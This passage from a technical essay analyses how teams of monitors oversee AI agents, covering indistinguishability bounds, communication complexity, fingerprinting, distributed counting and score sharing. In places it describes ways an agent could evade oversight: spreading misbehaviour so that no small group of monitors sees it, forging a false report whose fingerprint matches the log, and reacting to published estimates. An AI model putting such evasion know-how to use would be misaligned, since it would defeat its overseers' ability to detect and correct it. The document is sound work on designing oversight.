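The definition allows k monitors to learn nothing while k + 1 learn everything. Suppose ten monitors each see one bit, the first three bits follow the parity example, and the other seven are coin tosses unrelated to the agent's conduct. No pair of monitors learns anything, but monitors 1, 2 and 3 together learn everything. The other seven learn nothing even if they all pool their views, so which monitors pool matters more than how many do. In Shamir's scheme, by contrast, any group that reaches the threshold can recover the secret. *Approximate degree, secret sharing, and concentration phenomena* (Bogdanov, Mande and colleagues, 2019) describes a general family of such all-or-nothing pairs based on error-correcting codes, which also make groups of bits satisfy parity checks.

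The same paper shows that the jump disappears when the distributions are symmetric, meaning that the probability of a run depends only on how many channels show a 1. If two symmetric distributions are k-wise indistinguishable, the total variation distance between what a group of K monitors observes under each is at most about K^(3/2) · e^(−k²/1156K), for any K from k + 1 up to n/64. When k is large enough compared with √K, enlarging the group from k to K monitors barely helps it tell the two distributions apart.

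This left larger groups unexplained. Williamson (2021), in *Sharp indistinguishability bounds from non-uniform approximations*, found how much exactly one extra monitor can add for groups of any size short of the whole team, up to a factor polynomial in n. It was still possible that misbehaviour could be completely hidden from, say, half the monitors and clear to three quarters of them. In May 2026, Williamson (2026), in *Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability*, ruled this out. If two symmetric distributions are k-wise indistinguishable, then for any group of t monitors, with k < t < n,

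TV ≤ n^O(1) · 2^(n·I(k/n) − t·I(k/t)),

where I(x) = ½[(1 + x) log₂(1 + x) + (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)]. The exponent is negative for every k above 0. If k and t are fixed fractions of n, the distance therefore shrinks exponentially as the team grows. A more explicit form of the bound in the same paper gives these values:

| Channels | Completely hidden from every group of | Group that pools its views | Total variation distance at most |
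|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 50 | About 0.00000001 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | About 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 750 | Less than 10⁻²⁰ |

Under symmetry, a group of t monitors in effect sees a random sample of the channels. If two distributions look the same in every sample of k, they can differ only in fine patterns in the total number of 1s, such as whether it is odd or even. Sampling blurs these fine patterns the most. Williamson makes this exact by writing the difference as a sum of standard polynomials and showing that sampling shrinks the higher-degree terms more. The paper also constructs distributions that nearly reach the bound, so the bound cannot be improved much.

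The exception is a group that contains all or nearly all of the monitors. With parity, which is symmetric, the group learns nothing until the last monitor joins, and then it knows for certain. The table's figure for 750 out of 1,000 monitors shows how large a group can get before it learns much. If a company has many interchangeable channels, such as similar requests from one account, and the misbehaviour is perfectly hidden from any half of them, pooling most of the channels may reveal almost nothing.

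### Would real misbehaviour be this evenly spread?

These theorems are about probability distributions in general, and none shows that an AI agent behaves this way. Xu's test with two customers' data did measure language models on identical views, but Xu used a coin toss to make them identical. There are good reasons to doubt that an agent's conduct would match so exactly without such a design.

The three-monitor example hides misbehaviour from every pair only if all four kinds of bad run are equally likely. Suppose half of the bad runs are 111 and the other three kinds share the rest equally. Monitors 1 and 2 then see 11 in half of bad runs but only a quarter of ordinary ones, which gives a distance of 1/4. Each monitor alone sees a 1 in two thirds of bad runs and half of ordinary ones, a distance of 1/6. No pair's readings ever prove that a run is bad, but every pair can distinguish bad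 runs from ordinary ones better than chance. Any habit that makes one kind of bad run more common than another can give small groups of monitors similar evidence.

Small traces add up over repeated runs. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study how many independent samples it takes to decide which of two known distributions produced them. If both are equally likely beforehand and the allowed chance of error is a small δ, the number is about

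log(1/δ) / h²(P, Q), where h²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ √(P(v)Q(v)),

up to a constant factor. The quantity h² is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For an error of 1%, this gives roughly 135 runs for a pair of monitors in the uneven example and 320 for one monitor.

This reply works against an agent that misbehaves the same way in every run, but it is much weaker against occasional misbehaviour. If only 1% of the agent's runs are bad, its overall record differs from an ordinary one by a hundredth as much, and detection takes about ten thousand times as many runs, or some three million for the single monitor. Even then, the monitor learns that the agent sometimes misbehaves but not which runs were bad. The reply fails entirely if the first bad run does irreversible damage, or if bad and ordinary runs look exactly the same to the monitor, because more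 runs then add no information.

Traces can also add up across channels. Suppose that each of 100 channels independently shows a 1 in 50% of ordinary runs and 55% of bad runs. The distance between ordinary and bad runs is only 0.05 for a single monitor, but about 0.38 for someone who counts the 1s on all 100 channels. Misbehaviour that is nearly invisible to each monitor may therefore be much easier for the team to detect, and exact indistinguishability is a poor model of it.

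Williamson's results include a version of this for symmetric distributions that are only approximately indistinguishable. By this result, if a large group, short of nearly the whole team, can detect the misbehaviour reasonably well, then groups half its size must also see some difference. That difference may be small, but it shrinks polynomially rather than exponentially as the team grows, so repeated runs can help detect it. The result doesn't carry over to channels that play different roles, as the example with three relevant monitors out of ten shows. An agent's commands and its written reasoning are not interchangeable, so symmetry is a better model of many similar sessions than of many different kinds of log.

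Another reason for doubt is that many harmful acts, such as deleting a production database, are visible in a single channel. Ordinary runs rarely or never contain such a command, so the distance for the monitor that reads commands is close to 1 whatever the other channels show. This objection is weak for rules about how acts relate to each other, such as a rule that reports must match deeds, because a false report and the deed it misdescribes can each look ordinary on their own.

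Misuse spread over many sessions lies between these extremes. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes threats that are visible only in aggregate, in which a classifier that judges each message alone passes every one. Unlike in the parity example, the evidence usually builds up gradually. Suppose a harmful project needs ten pieces of information, each with an innocent use. Half of ordinary accounts ask for any given piece, independently of the other pieces, while an account pursuing the project asks for all ten. The distance is then 1/2 for a monitor that checks for one piece, 3/4 for two monitors that check for different pieces, and 1 − 1/1024 for all ten together. With parity, the corresponding distances would be 0, 0 and 1.

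Keeping a record across sessions is useful when evidence builds up gradually. *Magnet* (2026) proposes keeping a running union of the capabilities that a user has gathered across sessions. Innocent sessions and repeated requests add nothing to the union, and each new component stays in it. This works because the harm comes from accumulating parts, so a new part can only increase suspicion of the account. Under a parity rule, one more observation could turn a bad run into an ordinary one, so a running total would not help until it covered the complete set.

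### Overlapping and randomly assigned views

Giving monitors overlapping views can greatly improve their chance of catching a violation that shows only when someone compares two particular channels. Suppose there are twenty channels and each monitor can read five. Four monitors can cover all the channels without overlap, but only 40 of the 190 possible pairs then fall within one monitor's view. The team will miss violations in the other 150 pairs unless its members pool their views. If each monitor gets five channels at random instead, it has a 1 in 19 chance of receiving any given pair. With fifty such monitors, there is a 93% chance that at least one can make the comparison, but together they have to read more than twelve times as much as the original four.

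If the misbehaviour is hidden from every group of five channels, then a monitor with five channels does no better than chance, however the company chose its channels and however much they overlap with other monitors' channels. The monitors' verdicts can still be informative together, as in the ten-channel OR example. Bogdanov and colleagues (2016) give a more extreme example. They construct distributions that are hidden from any 99% of the channels, yet a rule that raises an alarm if any one of many small checks succeeds can tell them apart with a small error. The checks overlap, and each reads only a number of bits proportional to log n. However, the channels in this construction carry long strings instead of single bits, and the distributions were designed to suit the rule, so misbehaviour that doesn't fit the checks could still escape them.

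The same paper proves that no rule of this kind can achieve an advantage of 1/3 if the misbehaviour is hidden from groups close enough in size to the full team. But this limit applies only to enormous teams. It rules out nothing for a team with a million channels and a million checks of two channels each.

Behaviour may not need to be very complicated to be hidden from large groups of monitors yet detectable by a simple rule. Bogdanov and colleagues (2016) show that circuits of constant depth, among the simplest models of computation, can generate some distributions with this property. In *Bounded Indistinguishability for Simple Sources*, Bogdanov, Dinesh and colleagues have since begun a systematic study of which simply generated distributions have it. There are stronger grounds for optimism in practice, because harmful acts often leave a trace in a single log, and a match across every channel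 has to be exact to withstand long observation.

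## How much the monitors must communicate

Monitors can sometimes pool what they know without sending their full logs. One bit from each monitor is enough in the false-report case, and two totals are enough in the approval-count case. Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how few bits parties with separate inputs can exchange and still compute a function of all the inputs. Andrew Yao introduced it in 1979 to study distributed computing. Its theorems apply to a team of monitors because each monitor's view is a separate input.

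The parties agree in advance on a protocol, which fixes who sends what and when. They can then do any amount of computation, and only the bits they send count. A protocol is measured by the number of bits it uses on the worst possible inputs, and the communication complexity of a function is the smallest such number among all protocols that compute it. Because computation is unlimited, a lower bound holds for every team of monitors, however capable its members are.

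*Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model* (Braverman, Ellen and colleagues, 2013) uses the coordinator model, which has k players with private inputs and a coordinator with no input. Each player has a private channel to the coordinator but none to the other players, and communication is measured as the total number of bits sent on all channels in both directions. In oversight, the players are monitors and the coordinator is a hub, such as a server that collects their reports. Chattopadhyay and Mukhopadhyay (2018) point out in *Tribes Is Hard in the Message Passing Model* that the players can always send the coordinator everything, which takes nk bits if each monitor's view is n bits long. Some questions, but not all, need far fewer bits.

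| Question for the hub | Cost if the answer must always be right | Cost if a tiny chance of error is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Did any of 20 monitors raise an alarm? | 20 bits | About the same |
| Are there more uses than approvals, with counts up to a million? | 20 bits from each of two monitors | Little to gain |
| Does a million-bit report match a million-bit log? | At least a million bits | 40 bits from each of two monitors |
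| Did any of a million items pass through both of two channels? | At least a million bits | In the order of a million bits |
| Did any of a million items pass through all of 20 channels? | In the order of 20 million bits | In the order of 20 million bits |

### Verdicts and counts

Any rule that turns one-bit verdicts into a decision costs one bit per monitor. This covers the any-alarm rule, the voucher rule and XOR.

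Comparing counts takes a little more communication. Writing down a number up to N takes about log₂ N bits, which is 20 bits for a million and 40 for a trillion. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, proves that no protocol can compare two numbers without error using fewer bits. To see why in the approval-count case, suppose the monitors exchange the same messages when both counts are 5 as when both are 8. Each monitor's messages depend only on its own count and the messages it has received so far. With 5 approvals and 8 uses, the approval monitor would therefore behave as if both counts were 5, the use monitor would behave as if both were 8, and neither would receive anything unexpected. The messages would be the same again, and the team would clear a run with three unapproved uses. So each of the N + 1 cases where the counts match needs its own sequence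 of messages, which takes at least log₂(N + 1) bits.

### Matching a report against a log

The monitors must communicate more to catch a false report when the report is longer than one bit. Suppose the agent submits an n-bit record of everything it changed, and a monitor of its actions keeps a log in the same format. There are 2ⁿ possible honest runs, in which the report and the log are identical. If two of these runs produced the same messages, the monitors would also send those messages when the report came from one run and the log from the other, and a false report would pass. To avoid all errors, the monitors must therefore exchange at least n bits. For a million-bit log (125 kilobytes), sending the log itself is about as good as any error-free protocol.

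If the company accepts a tiny chance of error, the monitors can send far fewer bits. They share a list of random patterns, each of which selects about half of the positions in the record. For each pattern, a monitor counts the 1s at the selected positions and sends 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. For example, suppose the report is 1011, the log is 1001 and a pattern selects positions 1, 3 and 4. The report has three 1s at those positions and the log has two, so the monitors send the hub different bits, which shows that the records differ.

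A single pattern exposes any given mismatch with probability exactly 1/2. Adding or removing a position where the records differ always changes whether the two monitors' bits agree, so half of all patterns give bits that disagree. The probability that 40 independent patterns all miss a mismatch is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The 40 bits a monitor computes from these patterns are a fingerprint of its record. The two monitors send 80 bits in total instead of a million, and the test never raises a false alarm because identical records always have identical fingerprints. *Quantum Computing* (2019), a set of lecture notes, explains that the answer depends on every bit of the record, but the other party can get it without learning every bit.

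The patterns are bulky, because forty of them for a million-bit record amount to 40 million random bits. The monitors can avoid storing so much if one of them sends the random choice along with the fingerprint. *Communication Complexity* (2010) gives an explicit test of this kind that costs about

2 log₂ n + 2 log₂(1/ε) bits,

where ε is the chance of missing a mismatch. For a million-bit log and one chance in a trillion, this is about 120 bits. One way to reach that figure is to treat the record as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculate its value at a random point, modulo a prime of about 60 bits. The monitor sends the point and the value. Two different polynomials with a million coefficients have the same value at fewer than a million points, out of about 10¹⁸ possible ones.

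This is typical. Newman's theorem, which Roughgarden proves, shows that randomness the parties share in advance never saves more than about log n bits compared with randomness that one party draws and sends. The saving is larger if the monitors can't receive messages from each other or from the hub. *Adjacency Sketches in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports that testing equality takes about √n bits when each monitor sends a single message and they have no common seed. A million-bit log would then need messages of roughly a thousand bits. Roughgarden notes that in practice people sometimes replace the shared randomness with a hash function published in advance.

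Publishing the function in advance can be a mistake when the agent under suspicion writes the record. The one-in-a-trillion chance that different records share a fingerprint applies only if the records do not depend on the random patterns. There are 2^1,000,000 possible logs and only 2⁴⁰ fingerprints, so once the patterns are fixed, every log shares its fingerprint with an enormous number of others. An agent that knew the patterns might produce a false report with the right fingerprint, so the monitors should draw the patterns after both records are final or keep them where the agent cannot read them. If they reuse the patterns, the agent must not be able to learn about them from which reports passed. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes research on the harder case where inputs may depend on the shared randomness, and mentions that efficient protocols for testing equality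 exist there too. The monitors could also use a longer cryptographic hash, which relies on it being too hard to compute different inputs with the same hash.

Fingerprints also test only for exact equality. Even an accurate written summary of a session never matches the log bit for bit, so the method suits structured records such as lists of changed files. A failed test shows only that the records differ. To find the first difference, the monitors can compare fingerprints of the first half of their records, then split whichever half contains the difference and repeat. For a million-bit record, this takes 20 steps and about 1,600 bits of communication.

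### Items that pass through every channel

Some rules forbid overlap instead of mismatch. Suppose a company forbids an agent from approving payments it requested. One monitor sees which payments the agent requested, another sees which it approved, and a run is forbidden if any payment is on both lists. Computer scientists call this problem set disjointness. If there are n possible payments, each monitor's view is a string of n bits, with a 1 for every payment on its list.

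Doing this without error also takes at least n bits. For each set S of payments, there is an allowed run in which the agent requested exactly the payments in S and approved exactly those outside it, which gives 2ⁿ runs. If two of these runs, with different sets S and T, produced the same messages, the monitors would also send those messages when the agent requested S and approved everything outside T, or requested T and approved everything outside S. At least one of these two runs contains a payment that the agent both requested and approved, so the team would miss it.

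Randomness does not solve this problem. Braverman and colleagues cite proofs by Kalyanasundaram, Schnitger and Razborov that two parties need a number of bits proportional to n even if they may sometimes be wrong. Fingerprints work for equality because half of all random patterns expose any difference, even a single bit. A short random summary does not reveal a single shared payment among a million in this way, and the lower bound rules out any other short summary that would.

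The amount of communication required grows with the number of monitors. Suppose each payment goes through 20 stages, each with its own monitor, and the rules forbid an agent from handling the same payment at all 20, since nobody else would have checked it. Braverman and colleagues prove that k parties need a number of bits proportional to nk, if k is at least proportional to log n. Chattopadhyay and Mukhopadhyay remove this condition, so the bound covers any team of two or more. With a million payments (n) and 20 monitors (k), nk is 20 million bits. Neither theorem specifies the constant, so a protocol might need only a fraction of that, but no protocol can improve on sending everything by more than a constant factor.

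### Why every monitor has to contribute so much

The proof starts from two simple protocols. In the first, all the monitors send their whole lists to the hub, so the hub learns a great deal and the monitors learn nothing. In the second, the hub takes the payments one at a time and asks the monitors in turn whether they saw the agent handle it, stopping as soon as one says no. The hub then learns much less, at most about n log k bits, but each monitor that receives a question learns that all the earlier ones answered yes. Braverman and colleagues show that no protocol can avoid both kinds of disclosure.

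They construct inputs that make the hub's job as hard as possible. For each payment, a hidden switch selects one of two modes. In the easy mode, each monitor saw the agent handle the payment with probability 1/2, so the hub can rule the payment out after a few questions. In the hard mode, every monitor but one saw it, and the hub has to find the exception, which takes about ten questions on average with 20 monitors.

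The monitors can't save communication by having only the one that did not see a hard payment report it, because that monitor also did not see about half of the easy payments and can't distinguish the two kinds. If it reports every payment it did not see, it sends a number of bits proportional to n, and so does every other monitor. If the hub first tells the monitors which payments are hard, the length of that message is also proportional to n, and the hub has to send it k times. Either way, the total is of order nk bits.

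Braverman and colleagues turn this into a proof about all protocols by adding what the hub learns about the monitors' lists to what the monitors learn about the switches. They show that this sum is at least proportional to k for a single payment, and n times as large for n payments. Since a message cannot carry more information than it has bits, the total number of bits sent must be at least proportional to nk.

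Twenty million bits is only 2.5 megabytes, which any office network can carry in a second or so. The worst case is therefore practical as a single check at the end of the day. It requires far more resources if the hub repeats the whole comparison every second, or if the hub is a language model that has to read the lists. If each monitor saw half of the payments, the 20 lists would have ten million entries between them, so an ordinary program should do the comparison.

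### When an overlap is cheaper to find

The bound concerns the worst case, and many real cases are easier. Even one short list reduces how much the monitors must communicate. Suppose one monitor saw only 100 payments. It sends their numbers to the hub, at 20 bits each. The hub passes the list to the other 19 monitors, and each replies with 100 bits marking which of these payments it also saw. The total is about 42,000 bits, even if the other monitors saw hundreds of thousands of payments each.

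A promise about the data also reduces the communication needed. Suppose the company knows that either no payment is on more than one list, or a single payment is on all 20 and there is no other overlap. Any two monitors can then settle the question, because a payment on both their lists must be on all of them. The shortest list has at most about 50,000 payments, and fewer than 300,000 bits are enough to describe it. For this version, Braverman and colleagues cite a lower bound of order n/k, here 50,000 bits, which holds even if every monitor can read every message. If innocent payments can appear on two lists, the promise is false and the shortcut will raise false alarms.

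Letting all the monitors read every message also reduces the communication needed to answer the original question, from order nk bits to at most about n log k, or roughly 4 million bits in the example. The monitors can take turns posting the payments they did not see, skipping any already posted, so each payment is posted at most once. But this total counts each message once, although 20 monitors have to read it, and reading is much of the expense of running language models.

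Approximate answers can require even less communication. If the company only wants to know whether one agent handled every stage of at least 1% of all payments, the monitors can choose the same 500 payments at random and report only on those. This takes 10,000 bits and, if the agent did handle that many, finds at least one such payment with a probability above 99%. The same method would almost never find a single bad payment among a million.

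### Keeping a running total

So far the hub has computed its answer only once, but companies often want a continuously updated answer, such as whether an account has exceeded a limit across many services. *Tight Bounds for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (Woodruff and Zhang, 2011) studies a model for this called distributed functional monitoring, which Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi proposed in 2008. Each of k sites receives a stream of events, and a coordinator must continuously track the approximate value of some function of all the streams combined.

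A limit on a total is one of the easiest cases. *Monitoring of Domain-Related Problems in Distributed Data Streams* (Bemmann, Biermeier and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual form of the task. The hub must raise an alarm once the total reaches a threshold τ and stay silent while the total is at most (1 − ε)τ. In between, it may do either. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 requests, the tolerance ε is 1%, and there are 20 monitors. If each monitor sends a message after every 50 requests it sees, at most 49 requests per monitor, or 980 in total, are unreported at any time. The hub can therefore safely wait until the reported total passes 99,000 before raising the alarm, and it receives about 2,000 messages instead of one for each of the 100,000 requests.

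If the company wants to know the total at all times, to within a fixed percentage, each monitor can report its count whenever it has grown by a factor of 1 + ε since its last report. *Randomized Algorithms for Tracking Distributed Count, Frequencies, and Ranks* (2011) describes this rule. The number of messages is proportional to

(k/ε) log N,

where N is the final total. With 20 monitors, a million events each and a tolerance of 1%, fewer than 28,000 messages replace 20 million. No protocol without randomness can improve on this by more than a constant factor, but random reporting reduces the k in the formula to √k, as long as ε is at most 1/√k.

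Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer (2025), in *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting*, give a protocol that achieves this. It works in rounds. At the start of each round, the hub collects the exact total n₀ from all the sites. During the round, a site that sees an event sends the message "1" with probability p ≈ √k/(εn₀). After receiving B messages in the round, the hub estimates the total as n₀ + B/p. After k messages, it starts a new round. With 100 sites, a tolerance of 1% and a total of a million at the start of the round, p is one in a thousand. The round lasts for about 100,000 events, and the random error at the end is typically about 10,000, which is 1% of a million.

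The protocol in the 2011 paper used the same amount of communication, but its analysis assumed that the events do not depend on the hub's published estimates. Cohen and colleagues show that the estimates can become inaccurate if the events do depend on them. This matters in oversight because an agent may be able to see a usage figure and react to it. Cohen and colleagues' own protocol keeps its guarantee even if the source of the events can read every message. It treats all sites alike, so which site receives an event does not affect the distribution of the estimates.

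Other running questions require more communication. Woodruff and Zhang show that tracking the number of different items across k sites, such as the different documents an account has opened, takes k/ε² bits, up to logarithmic factors. For 20 monitors, k/ε² is 2,000 at a tolerance of 10% and 200,000 at a tolerance of 1%. They also note that for many functions, the communication required becomes proportional to the number of possible items if counts can go down as well as up.

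The approval-count rule has a similar difficulty. It depends on the number of unused approvals, which rises with each approval and falls with each use. If the two totals are a million and a million and one, knowing each to within 1% isn't enough to tell whether the agent has broken the rule. The monitors can send fewer messages when many approvals are unused. With 1,000 unused, for example, the use monitor can send nothing for the next 1,000 uses without missing a violation. But if the agent uses each approval as soon as it arrives, the monitors must report nearly every event to check the rule immediately.

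Monitors also need fewer messages when little changes from one moment to the next. Bemmann and colleagues consider a server that must always know which values at least one node currently observes, for example which accounts are active on any of a company's services. Starting over at every step takes about one message per value per step. They instead keep one node as the representative for each value, and that node sends no messages until it stops observing the value. The expected number of messages is then proportional to log n times the smallest possible number of representative changes, where n is the number of nodes.

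### Measured costs without a hub

Some researchers in runtime verification have measured how much monitors communicate in running systems. In this field, a monitor checks a program's events against a formal rule while the program runs. When a system has several components and no central observer, each component gets its own monitor, and the monitors pass messages to each other until one of them reaches a verdict. The tests used ordinary programs and random event streams, not AI agents.

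*Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages* (Cornebize and Falcone, 2014) compared three methods on systems with three components. Its random tests gave these averages over 1,000 rules of the most complex kind tested:

| Method | Messages | Total bits | Extra events before a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All components report to one monitor | 91 | 272 | 0 |
| Monitors exchange observations and the last known state | 116 | 1,180 | 1.66 |
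| Monitors rewrite the rule and pass on what remains to be checked | 47 | 284,000 | 0.76 |

Rewriting the rule halved the number of messages but sent about a thousand times as many bits as the central monitor, because the remaining rule kept growing. Counting messages alone can therefore be very misleading. Both methods without a hub sent more data than reporting everything, partly because each component in these tests produced only one bit at a time, so there was little to save by not sending it. An agent's log is far longer than a summary of its state, so the comparison could well come out differently there.

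El-Hokayem and Falcone (2018), in *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications*, tested four methods on Chiron, a user interface system that they divided into four components. On one rule, the method that sent the fewest messages averaged 0.02 per round. It handed the unfinished check to whichever monitor could resolve its earliest open question. Central reporting averaged 2.95, and the method that gave each monitor a fixed part of the rule averaged 4.89, the most of the four. The method with fixed parts also produced average delays of about 134 and 117 rounds on two other rules, in runs of only 279 events. El-Hokayem and Falcone attribute this to the simple heuristic that divided the rules among the monitors. Splitting a rule badly can therefore hurt a company's monitoring more than choosing the wrong protocol.

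### Delay

A delay that is harmless in an audit may be serious in live monitoring. An agent that takes ten actions a second will take twenty more during a two-second check, unless the company makes it wait. Cornebize and Falcone prove that, if every monitor can send a message after every event, their method delays a verdict by at most one event per component. When they let all the monitors start messages, instead of only one, verdicts came sooner on several types of rule, but the number of messages doubled and their total size grew 1.7 times.

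Sending fewer bits often requires more exchanges. Finding the first mismatch between two records by repeated halving uses only 1,600 bits but needs 20 sequential exchanges, while sending the whole million-bit log takes one message. If each exchange takes a tenth of a second, the halving takes two seconds, and on a fast connection the full log would arrive sooner. A hub that queries the monitors one payment at a time could need millions of exchanges.

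### Privacy

Combining views can break rules even when each view is allowed on its own. *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (Dong, 2024) gives the example of a company with two servers. One links users to ID numbers, and the other links ID numbers to the websites they visited. The company may sell access to either server, but under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, it may not sell a customer access to both, because the customer could then work out which websites each user visited. A hub that collects logs from both servers is in the same position as that customer. It also puts the sensitive data in one place, where a single break-in exposes all of it.

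Sending less data reduces this risk but does not always remove it. A 40-bit fingerprint of a long log reveals very little, but if a field has only a few possible values, anyone who has the random patterns can work out the value from its fingerprint by trying each possibility.

Some questions can't be answered without extensive disclosure. It follows from Braverman and colleagues' theorem on overlaps that in any protocol for that problem, a constant fraction of the players must each either learn a number of bits proportional to n about the others' inputs or reveal that many about their own. Cryptography can control who can use what the players reveal. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson showed in the 1980s that if all members of a group follow the protocol, they can compute any function of their inputs without any coalition of fewer than half of them learning more than its own inputs and the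 answer imply. Braverman and colleagues note that perfect privacy of this kind is impossible in general if half or more of the members collude.

### False alarms

Adding monitors also adds false alarms. Suppose that each of 20 monitors wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, independently of the others, and that the team raises an alarm if any monitor does. The chance that none of them flags a harmless run is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the team raises a false alarm on about 18% of harmless runs. If reviewers can check 50 runs a week, the false alarms from about 275 harmless runs would take up all their time that week.

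Real monitors rarely make independent mistakes. If they all flag the same unusual but harmless runs, the team's false-alarm rate can be as low as 1%. If no two monitors ever flag the same harmless run, it is 20%. Twenty copies of one language model with similar instructions probably share more mistakes than twenty different programs do, which brings their false-alarm rate closer to 1% but also makes them likely to miss the same violations.

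To bring the team's false-alarm rate back to 1%, the company would have to limit each monitor, assuming they are independent, to flagging about 0.05% of harmless runs. A threshold that strict usually catches fewer bad runs. The company could instead require two alarms, which would lower the false-alarm rate to about 1.7%, but the team would then miss any violation that only one monitor can recognise.

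Under the voucher rule, adding monitors makes false alarms rarer, because any one monitor can clear a harmless run, but it also makes the team miss more bad runs. If each of 20 monitors wrongly vouches for 1% of bad runs, independently of the others, the team will clear about 18% of bad runs.

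## Sharing suspicion scores or summaries instead of logs

A monitor can also send less data by sharing a suspicion score or a written summary instead of its log. *FinHarness* combines two monitors' scores, and Anthropic's system for monitoring computer use combines summaries. Scores and summaries are short and easy for people to read, but they leave out information. Since the 1970s, mathematicians and economists have developed a theory of how people with different information come to agree, which can be used to describe precisely what is lost when monitors share only scores.

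### Why monitors that exchange scores end up agreeing

Suppose a monitor's score is its posterior, the probability that the run is forbidden given the monitor's view. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gave the possible trajectories before it saw anything. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

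To prove this, let P be the set of trajectories connected to the actual one by the chains that define common knowledge. If both scores are common knowledge, monitor 1 would give the score q₁ on every trajectory in P, and monitor 2 would give q₂. P divides into groups of trajectories that look the same to monitor 1. Forbidden trajectories make up a share q₁ of the probability in each group, so they make up a share q₁ of the probability in P as a whole. By the same argument for monitor 2, that share is also q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

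Two monitors can know each other's scores and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, the trajectories a, b, c and d are equally likely, and a and d are forbidden. Monitor 1 cannot distinguish a from b, or c from d. Monitor 2 recognises d but cannot distinguish a, b and c. If the actual trajectory is a, monitor 1's score is 1/2 and monitor 2's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's score before it is shared. They still disagree because monitor 2 cannot rule out c, where monitor 1 would not know monitor 2's score.

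Announcing the scores resolves the disagreement. When monitor 2 announces 1/3, both monitors can exclude d. In c, monitor 1 would then know that the run is allowed and would announce 0. It announces 1/2 instead, so monitor 2 excludes c and raises its score to 1/2. Neither monitor received an unexpected score, but each announcement changed what the monitors knew about each other.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that such an exchange always ends in agreement if each person has finitely many possible views. The two people take turns announcing their current posteriors, and each revises after hearing the other. Every announcement that changes anything rules out at least one possibility, so the changes must eventually stop. The posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

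### Two cases with the same scores

In the confidential-file case, suppose the four trajectories are equally likely. The file monitor scores a confidential read 1/2, because the data may have gone inside or outside the company, and scores an ordinary read 0. The destination monitor likewise scores an external send 1/2 and an internal send 0.

| Trajectory | File monitor's score | Destination monitor's score | Higher score | Correct answer |
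|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential, outside (forbidden) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Confidential, inside | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ordinary, outside | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ordinary, inside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent breaks the rule, both monitors announce 1/2. The file monitor can infer that the destination monitor saw data leave the company, since it would otherwise have announced 0. The destination monitor can likewise infer that the file was confidential. Both then announce 1, without having shared their logs.

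A hub could make the same inference from one score per monitor, but only if it treats the scores as evidence of what the monitors saw. Using the higher score amounts to the any-alarm rule and fails as before, while raising an alarm when the lower score is above 0 amounts to the voucher rule and works.

In the false-report case, again with four equally likely trajectories, the report monitor's score is 1/2 whether or not the agent reported doing the task, and the deed monitor's score is 1/2 whether or not the agent did it. Neither monitor learns anything from the other's score, because that score would have been 1/2 in any case. The monitors agree from the start and always will, without having pooled what they know, even though one bit from each log would settle whether the report was false.

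Lehrer and Samet, in *Agreeing to agree*, give a general condition for this kind of agreement. Two people can have common knowledge that their posteriors for an event are equal, under some common prior, exactly when there is a finite set of states with two properties. In every state in the set, it is common knowledge that neither person can tell whether the event occurred, and this remains true once the set itself is common knowledge. The four trajectories of the false-report case form such a set. The confidential-file case has no such set, because in every innocent trajectory at least one monitor can tell that the run is allowed. So if all four trajectories are possible, the monitors in that case always reach certainty by exchanging exact scores, whatever the prior.

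Two monitors' scores can match before their exchange has finished, even when the exchange will eventually lead to the right answer. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example in which two rational people announce 1/4 four times between them and then both move to 3/4. Most of the repetitions carry information, because each rules out views that would have made the speaker certain. The paper also proves that any finite sequence of announcements could be the start of a rational exchange, provided that nobody contradicts an announcement of exactly 0 or 1. A hub that stops as soon as two scores match may therefore stop too early, and an auditor cannot tell from the scores alone whether the monitors were reasoning well.

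### What a score leaves out

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed in 1982 that failures like the false-report case are rare. If people announce exact posteriors, then with probability 1 they reach in a single step the answer they would have reached by sharing all their information. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, an essay on the 1982 paper, illustrates this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether their numbers match. Each puts the chance at 1/6 whatever they rolled, so announcing it reveals nothing. If the dice are slightly unfair, with six different face probabilities ranging from 16.4% to 17.0%, each roll leads to a different announcement, which reveals the number.

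The same thing happens in the false-report case if the trajectories are not quite equally likely. Suppose the agent does the task and reports that it did in 26% of runs, doesn't do it and reports that it didn't in 24%, and makes each kind of false report in 25%. Each monitor's score is then about 49% if its bit is 1 and 51% if its bit is 0, so the report is false whenever the two scores differ.

This reassurance is weak for real monitors. The difference between 49% and 51% disappears if the monitors round to the nearest ten per cent, and a language model's score can easily vary by more than that when it reads the same log twice. The score in this example encodes the monitor's view but gives the hub almost no information about how suspicious the log is. Even with better calibration, a monitor needs 2ⁿ different scores to identify every possible log of n bits, each taking n bits to write down.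 A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so enormous numbers of different logs must get the same score.

A score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Someone who has seen one toss land heads puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads and one tail. If two people announce 2/3 and 1/3, the right compromise depends on how many tosses each has seen.

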